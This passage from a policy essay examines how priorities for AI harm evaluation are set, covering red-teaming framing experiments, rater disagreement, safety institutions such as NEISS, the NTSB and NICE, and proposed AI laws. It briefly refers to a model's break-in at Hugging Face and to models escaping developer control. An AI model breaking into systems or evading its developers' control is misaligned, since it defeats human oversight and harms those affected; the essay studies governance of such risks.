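Officials can also change priorities without a change in public concern. When the British government took bias out of its AI institute's remit, it cited no evidence that people had become less worried about bias. Opinion surveys therefore can't rule out that talk of extinction caused the decision, though this case doesn't show that it did.

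The experiments also differed from an availability cascade because participants read five headlines alone, without hearing other people's alarm. Months of coverage could have a different effect on the public, and another on the officials and funders who divide the money.

### How AI evaluators rate and find harms

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, told AI agents to try to get harmful answers out of five models, and varied whether the instructions named physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy. Across more than 20,000 attempts, a typical change in the harm named altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the model tested. Increases of that size would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

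The kind of harm an evaluator is told to look for can therefore affect the result almost as much as the choice of model. The comparison is rough because it covers only three kinds of harm and five models. Feffer and colleagues chose the harms themselves and used no human testers, so the experiment measures how the choice of harm affects the result, not how people make that choice.

The choice of evaluator also affects an audit's result. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested AI systems as auditors, and two of them gave very different figures for how often the same Chinese model complied with harmful requests.

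Human experts can disagree just as much. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is often considered the minimum acceptable, their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. With only three raters, the study can't show how common each view is. But a company that hires a few clinicians to score its model is also choosing between such philosophies, perhaps without knowing it.

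Personal experience may influence ratings too. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, each of the four raters considered the categories that matched their own disability most harmful, though they all ranked the categories in almost the same order. The wording of a request can matter more than who rates it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that dangerous requests with the same meaning but different wording received harm ratings up to 100 points apart.

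### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have tested how human evaluators choose which AI harms to examine. No one seems to have randomly varied who selects or pays an AI evaluator, as Duflo and colleagues did with pollution auditors, or measured whether alarming news changes how officials divide a fixed testing budget. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may partly explain why their experts' top concerns differed from the severity ratings, but they did not test this.

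Safeguards are untested too. The research organisation RAND told the peer reviewers of *AI Security Priorities* (2026) about the authors' financial interests and asked whether the scoring method could favour those interests. The precaution is sensible, but nobody knows whether it changes the priorities that such reports recommend.

Researchers could adapt the method used in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where people choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI that differ in purpose, in who regulates and in whether the rules are national or international. The new experiment could offer pairs of testing programmes that divide the same budget differently among harms. People would then have to make the trade-off that they could avoid when answering Hoes and Gilardi's questions.

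A researcher could ask professional evaluators to plan 100 hours of evaluation for the same model, telling half that the client is the developer and half that it is a regulator. If evaluators assigned an average of 20 hours to discrimination, with a standard deviation of 15 hours, the researcher would need about 140 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-hour shift. Detecting a ten-hour shift would require only about 35 in each, which is more realistic in such a small field. The result would show whether the client affects how evaluators divide their time, but judging which group chose better would also require an estimate of the harm each plan would prevent.

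## Institutions that tie priorities to measured harm, and where they failed

Institutions in product safety, transport and medicine have decades of documented successes and failures in keeping their priorities close to real harm. AI evaluators face the same problem, and nobody has run an experiment to show how they could solve it.

### Counting injuries without the news

In the early 1970s the US Consumer Product Safety Commission set up the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which collects data from a random sample of about 100 hospitals with emergency departments. Coders read the emergency records at each hospital and log every injury that involved a consumer product, with the patient's age, the diagnosis and a short account of what happened. A child treated at one of these hospitals for a bunk bed injury is counted even if no reporter or lawyer hears of the case.

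Each case stands for similar cases across the country. If a hospital in the sample represents 50 hospitals and records 40 trampoline injuries, those count as 2,000 in the national estimate.

Under its rules, the commission sets priorities by the frequency and severity of injuries, whether the product caused them, how vulnerable the victims are and what action would cost. Frequency and severity alone were not enough. An early index that combined them ranked bicycles first and stairs close behind, but a federal agency could do far more about bicycle brakes than about falls on stairs.

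The counts have influenced the commission's decisions. In 2014 it restricted small, powerful magnets, which can tear a child's bowel if the child swallows more than one. A federal court struck down the rule in 2016, and the estimated number of children swallowing magnets rose. The commission issued a new rule in 2022, citing an estimated 2,400 emergency cases a year.

NEISS measures rare harms poorly. The commission treats an estimate as unreliable if it is below 1,200 injuries or rests on fewer than 20 cases. The system also misses illnesses that appear decades after exposure, because nobody in an emergency department would connect them to a product.

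A good system for counting injuries can also lose its funding or the people who use its data. In 2025, after staff cuts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, hospitals stopped recording injuries that did not involve consumer products, such as those from car crashes. The same year, President Trump dismissed three of the five members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

AI has no equivalent of NEISS, since its incident databases rely on news and volunteers. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) proposes a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms. Common definitions would make the numbers comparable, and verification would remove false reports, but it would not find unreported cases. NEISS uses hospital coders to find such cases, and a system for tracking AI harms could borrow that approach.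 Hospitals could record whether a chatbot played a part in a self-harm emergency, and bank regulators could check a random sample of fraud claims for cloned voices.

Measuring discrimination would need a different method, because a rejected job applicant has no reason to report the rejection to a hospital or a bank. Researchers could send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age or race, and measure how often the hiring tool treats the two differently.

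### Investigators who cannot regulate

Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, because a regulator that investigates an accident may have to criticise its own rules. The board determines the probable cause of an accident, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone. The law requires it to investigate civil aviation accidents in the United States, so it does not choose crashes by how much publicity they get.

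The NTSB reports that recipients have acted on more than 80% of its recommendations, but that figure counts a new warning label the same as a national safety system. The board's best-known failure involved a national safety system. In 1970 it recommended technology to stop trains automatically before a collision, and railways resisted the cost for decades. Although the investigators had identified the harm correctly, Congress required the technology only in 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people. The railways finished installing it in 2020. By then, the NTSB had investigated more than 150 accidents that the technology could have prevented, in which about 300 people died.

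The board also depends on industry for information. It invites manufacturers and airlines to join its investigations because they know the equipment, but it excludes them from the final analysis. Its independence from government is also limited. No more than three of its five members may belong to one party, but in May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term ended.

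METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face resembled the NTSB's work, but no law gave METR the right to investigate or required OpenAI to answer its findings. An AI investigation board would need both powers, and a rule for choosing cases that did not depend on how much press coverage they received.

### A price that everyone can see

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) states its main trade-off, between health benefit and cost, as a number. It measures benefit in *quality-adjusted life years*, each equal to one year in full health. For about two decades, it generally recommended a medicine if each extra quality-adjusted life year cost less than £20,000 to £30,000.

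Since 2022 NICE has also multiplied health gains for people with severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how much healthy life the disease takes from them. If a medicine costs £30,000 more than existing treatment and adds 0.8 units of health, the extra cost per unit is £37,500 without the multiplier and about £22,100 with a multiplier of 1.7.

| Severity weight | Weighted gain | Cost per unit |
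|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | £37,500 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | £31,250 |
| 1.7 | 1.36 | about £22,100 |

Under a £30,000 limit, only patients in the most severe group would get the medicine. People who disagree with that result can see which number determined it. NICE's committees include lay members, and it publishes its reasoning and consults on drafts. Companies and patient groups can appeal if they think it acted unfairly or unreasonably. The European Ombudsman, by contrast, could only suggest that the Commission encourage the bodies writing Europe's AI standards to be more open.

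A published number can still be wrong. Health economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the health service produced an extra unit of health for about every £13,000 it spent elsewhere. If they were right, paying £30,000 for one unit means other patients lose about 2.3 units.

Pressure can also change NICE's threshold. Drug companies had long complained that Britain paid too little for new medicines, and in 2025 several cancelled or paused British investments while President Trump threatened tariffs on imported drugs. On 1 December 2025 the two governments announced a deal in which Britain would raise NICE's threshold range to £25,000–£35,000 and the United States would exempt British medicines from the tariffs. British ministers also sought a new legal power to direct NICE on the threshold, which NICE had previously set itself.

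Under the new upper limit, patients with a severity weight of 1.2 would also get the medicine in the table. NICE expected the change to allow three to five more medicines or uses a year. By the York estimate, however, other patients would lose about 2.7 units for each unit bought at £35,000.

Whether this was capture depends on how one values the tariff relief and investment that Britain hoped to gain, and a government may reasonably trade one public interest for another. Outsiders could see more of this change than of the one in the EU code. They knew the old weight, the new weight, the date and who had asked for the change, so economists could estimate the damage within days. Discrimination moved down the EU code's list without any number changing, so nobody can say how much weight it lost.

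### When the maker rates the hazard

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the company that makes a product also decides how dangerous its parts are. The plane's flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

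American aviation rules match scrutiny to the severity of a possible failure:

| Rating | Acceptable frequency |
|---|---|
| Major | About once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | About once in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | About once in a billion, and never from a single fault |

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". A "catastrophic" rating would have made the standard 10,000 times stricter and ruled out dependence on one sensor. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. According to the NTSB, Boeing tested this in a simulator but did not reproduce the alarms that a failed sensor would also set off.

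Boeing later made the software about four times as powerful, but sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) no certification documents describing the change. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, and some of the agency's key engineers did not know about the new version. The low rating had therefore made it less likely that anyone outside Boeing would find out it was too low.

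Boeing had a financial motive to play down the software because it had promised one airline a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. A congressional investigation found a 2013 record in which employees worried that calling MCAS a new function would bring more certification work and training. This is the kind of evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss ask for. It is stronger on training than on the hazard rating, since Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed FAA guidance and its engineers may have believed them.

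After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed. In 2020 Congress restricted the FAA's ability to delegate certification of new safety-critical features until the agency has checked the assumptions behind them.

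AI companies also rate their own hazards. OpenAI decides which capabilities meet its five criteria and which level a model has reached. An outside evaluator who checks only whether the company followed its own framework would miss a rating that was too low from the start.

### What the law makes developers report

Incident-reporting laws can reveal cases that never reach the news, but they depend on developers to notice incidents and admit them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has had the same problem with manufacturers, which must tell it about dangerous defects immediately. By the time Peloton told the commission about a defect in one of its treadmills, it had more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects being pulled underneath, including one of a child's death. In 2023, Peloton agreed to pay $19 million.

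The EU AI Act requires makers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. These include death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify, because the company is not critical infrastructure under EU law and "property" here appears to mean physical objects.

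California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It counts a loss of control as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would remove that condition and shorten the deadline to 72 hours.

| Rule | Would the Hugging Face break-in count? |
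|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not, on LawAI's reading |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the model deceived its maker in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER bill | Yes, if it amounted to a loss of control |

Signatories to the EU's code of practice are asked to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which fills part of the gap. But three governments using their own definitions could still publish three different accounts of how often models escape control. These rules would also reveal little about biased models. The EU definition covers breaches of fundamental rights, but a developer could report one only after learning that an employer's tool had rejected people unlawfully.

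The Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to amend the list of high-risk uses, taking account of harm that has already occurred as well as harm that could. The rule is sensible but narrow, because the Commission can add uses only within eight areas that the Act already names, such as employment and education. Companion chatbots do not obviously belong to any of them. A 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for listed uses to December 2027, so few incident reports about those uses are likely before then.

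Incident reports help only if someone reads them and acts on them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB found records of more than 15,000 occasions since late 2021 when planes and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport, including 85 when they were dangerously close. The FAA had the data but had not acted on the pattern. California's first public summary of AI incidents is due in January 2027, but it will be anonymous and aggregated, so outsiders will learn far less from it than from an NTSB report, which explains how a particular accident happened.

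### The industry's own standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body that would vet the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

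OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) says the three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but by late September they reportedly planned to set up their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that it would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

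Without government oversight, the new body would lack an essential part of the FINRA design it copies. Brokers pay for FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve its rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA can also expel a broker from the industry, whereas an AI company that disliked a voluntary body's verdict could leave the body.

FINRA has a government supervisor but has still missed serious harm because of how it defined its task. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned its predecessor or its staff that certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford's companies might be fraudulent. A later review commissioned by FINRA found that staff had doubted whether the certificates were securities, and so whether they could investigate. The fraud grew to about $7 billion before it collapsed in 2009.

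An AI body run by the leading companies would probably start from the harms those companies already track, such as biological weapons and automated AI research. It could make the tests for those harms more consistent and honest, but nothing in the reported plans would lead it to add discrimination to the list of harms.

Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies, including leading Chinese ones, test each other's models, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Rivals would have good reason to find faults, but they would look hardest for those their own products did not share.

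Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without measurement standards, a way to tell others about failed tests, and rules that force companies to fix what the tests reveal. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which Bogen and colleagues wrote for the Center, adds that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, and gives New York City's law on hiring audits as an example.

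### The FRONTIER bill

In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER bill in the House of Representatives. It contains several of the powers Bogen asked for. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out three tiers. Every developer of the most advanced models would have to report critical incidents and publish a risk report with each new model. "Large" developers, with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year. "Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion, would also have to retain a licensed outside verifier. The two upper tiers have minimum revenues as well.

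The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for 90 days at a time on a full finding. A verifier who found such a risk would have to refer it within 72 hours.

All of this depends on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which works as its list of harms. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have:

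- given help with a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon that was not publicly available;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight; or
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Neither discrimination nor thousands of separate suicides can ever meet this definition. An independent verifier would make the results more reliable for the items on the list, but would have no duty to look beyond it. The auditors in the Gujarat pollution trial worked under the same limit, because the regulator had already chosen which pollutants to measure.

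The bill would still let states regulate how people use AI and protect children, but it would stop them from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside verification and incident reporting. Its targets include California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Some groups objected to a single federal standard in the broader draft from which the bill came. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project strongly opposes that draft and that others want states to keep leading on AI protections. Overriding state laws could reduce protection, and it would also remove a safeguard against government capture, because California would no longer be collecting its own incident reports if a federal administration lost interest in them.

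#### How it would weigh risk against benefit

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company would have reduced risk enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is close to comparing expected harm with expected benefit, but the bill provides no common scale for measuring them.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 100 deaths a year, or $1.42 billion at the American government's value of $14.2 million per death. If the model brings $2 billion of benefits a year, it passes, but it would fail if the verifier counted catastrophic deaths double because of their effect on society. A more profitable model could carry more risk and still pass, even if the people at risk got none of the profit. The Under Secretary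 of Commerce who would run the system could settle these questions in regulations, and ought to publish the numbers as NICE does.

#### Who would check the checkers

For the middle tier, the bill comes close to repeating the 737 MAX mistake, because the company sets its own risk thresholds and the annual auditor checks whether it followed its own framework. Federal minimum requirements for the frameworks could prevent the laxest thresholds. The bill goes further for very large developers by requiring the licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

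An auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and its pay may not depend on the result. But the company still chooses the auditor and can hire a more lenient one next year. Very large developers would also choose their verifiers, but the verifiers would have to send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't keep it from the government. Verifiers would also have to report their sources of funding and could lose their licences if they missed serious weaknesses. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on the verifiers' independence from the AI industry.

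Independence from government gets less attention. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences. A verifier could therefore have more to fear from displeasing an administration than from displeasing a company.

Two smaller provisions also implicitly set priorities. The Under Secretary would have to review incident reports from developers, but only "may" review those from the public. Officials could raise the computing power and spending thresholds for the rules, but could not lower them. If new methods made dangerous models much cheaper to train, the rules would not cover their developers until Congress changed the bill.

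#### Support and prospects

OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Capture aimed at keeping out competitors is an unconvincing explanation, because the most expensive duties fall on the largest companies, not on smaller rivals. A more obvious attraction is having one federal rule instead of several state laws. OpenAI may also think the audits are worthwhile.

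The bill has also been susceptible to pressure from high-profile incidents. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, a Democratic sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, asked for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The incident provided new evidence that containment can fail, but the bill already covered models that evade control. No comparable event has drawn attention to what the bill leaves out.

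In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Why tail risks need a separate reserve

A rule that divides the testing budget according to recorded harm gives nothing to preventing a disaster that has not happened yet, and better counting would not change that.

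The rule can also take hours away from tests that work. Suppose an evaluator divides 1,000 hours according to last year's incidents, 600 frauds and 400 cases of self-harm. Testing leads developers to halve the cases of self-harm, while fraud stays the same. Next year self-harm makes up 200 of 800 incidents, so its share of the hours falls from 400 to 250, even though the tests may be keeping the number down.

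*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to collect. It responds to opponents of a California AI bill, who objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. This is a good argument for testing and disclosure, which produce information, but a weaker one for banning a model, since a ban can be expensive and may produce no information.

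Product safety offers a precedent for handling such harms separately. Because emergency departments cannot detect cancers that take decades to develop, Congress requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to consult a panel of seven independent scientists before it regulates a product for causing cancer, birth defects or genetic mutations. The commission chooses them from the National Academy of Sciences' nominees, and they may not have financial ties to the manufacturers. In 2008, Congress asked for one such panel to study phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic toys. The panel reported in 2014 and the commission banned five more phthalates from toys in 2017, a pace much too slow for an AI reserve.

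Evaluators could set aside a fixed share of their budget, say a fifth, for tail risks. A separate board would allocate that money using evidence that is available without a disaster, such as tests of dangerous capabilities, near misses and forecasts. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system based on bank regulation that combines this kind of evidence with measurements of recent conditions. The measurements would set the basic level of safeguards, and stricter ones would apply immediately if a model crossed a threshold announced in advance.

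Mehta also suggests weighting each hour of expert testing by the tester's independence and access, to check whether a test budget provides real scrutiny. Full access to the model would count as 1 and access only through its public interface as 0.2, so 1,000 hours by an independent team using the public interface would count for no more than 200 hours with full access. Mehta describes these values as placeholders, but they would stop a company from meeting a target with many hours of shallow testing.

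The reserve needs its own board because each part of the budget could lose money to the other. In quiet years, officials responsible for reducing fraud or self-harm would want to spend the reserve on those harms. After an alarming incident, people worried about catastrophe would want to take money from work on recorded harms. With a fixed split, either group would have to ask openly for a change.

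The board could be captured too, particularly by a funder or a movement focused on one catastrophe. Its members should come from several fields and serve fixed terms, and no single funder should pay for most of its work. No formula gives the right size for the reserve, so a legislature should set it publicly and review it on a schedule.

The reserve should not cover every harm that databases miss. Biased hiring and dependence on chatbots are common enough to measure, but nobody counts them. Better sampling would bring them into the main budget, whereas in the reserve they would compete with pandemics for money.

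### How the designs compare

The ratings below reflect how well each design protects against five ways that priorities can stop tracking harm. The proposals have no record yet, so their ratings are based on their published or reported terms.

| Design | Salience | Industry capture | Government capture | Funder capture | Blindness to harms with no record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital sampling (NEISS) | Strong: coders log every case | Strong: makers do not supply the data | Weak: officials can cut or ignore it | Partial: it lost data when one agency cut staff | Weak |
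| Independent investigation (NTSB) | Partial: fixed case selection in aviation, but action may wait for a disaster | Partial: relies on makers' knowledge | Partial: split membership, but a president dismissed a member | Strong: public money | Weak |
| Published threshold (NICE) | Strong: one rule for all medicines | Partial: pressure moved it, visibly | Partial: ministers moved it, visibly | Strong: mostly public money | Partial: can use forecasts |
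| Maker's own hazard rating (737 MAX) | Partial: set before any accident | Weak | Partial: depends on the regulator's checks | Weak: the maker pays | Partial: looks ahead, if the assumptions are right |
| Incident reports required by law | Partial: covers cases outside the news | Weak: makers decide what to report | Partial: several governments collect them | Strong: a legal duty, not a grant | Weak |
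| Industry standards body | Unclear | Weak: no outside supervisor | Strong: no government control | Weak if members pay | Partial: tests before release |
| FRONTIER bill | Partial: fixed definition, open to amendment after incidents | Partial: licensed verifiers, chosen by the developer | Weak: one department licenses them | Partial: verifiers report their funding | Partial: covers listed catastrophes only |
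| Separate reserve for tail risk | Strong if the split is fixed | Partial: depends on the board | Partial: depends on appointments | Partial: needs several funders | Strong for catastrophes, weak for slow or hidden harms |
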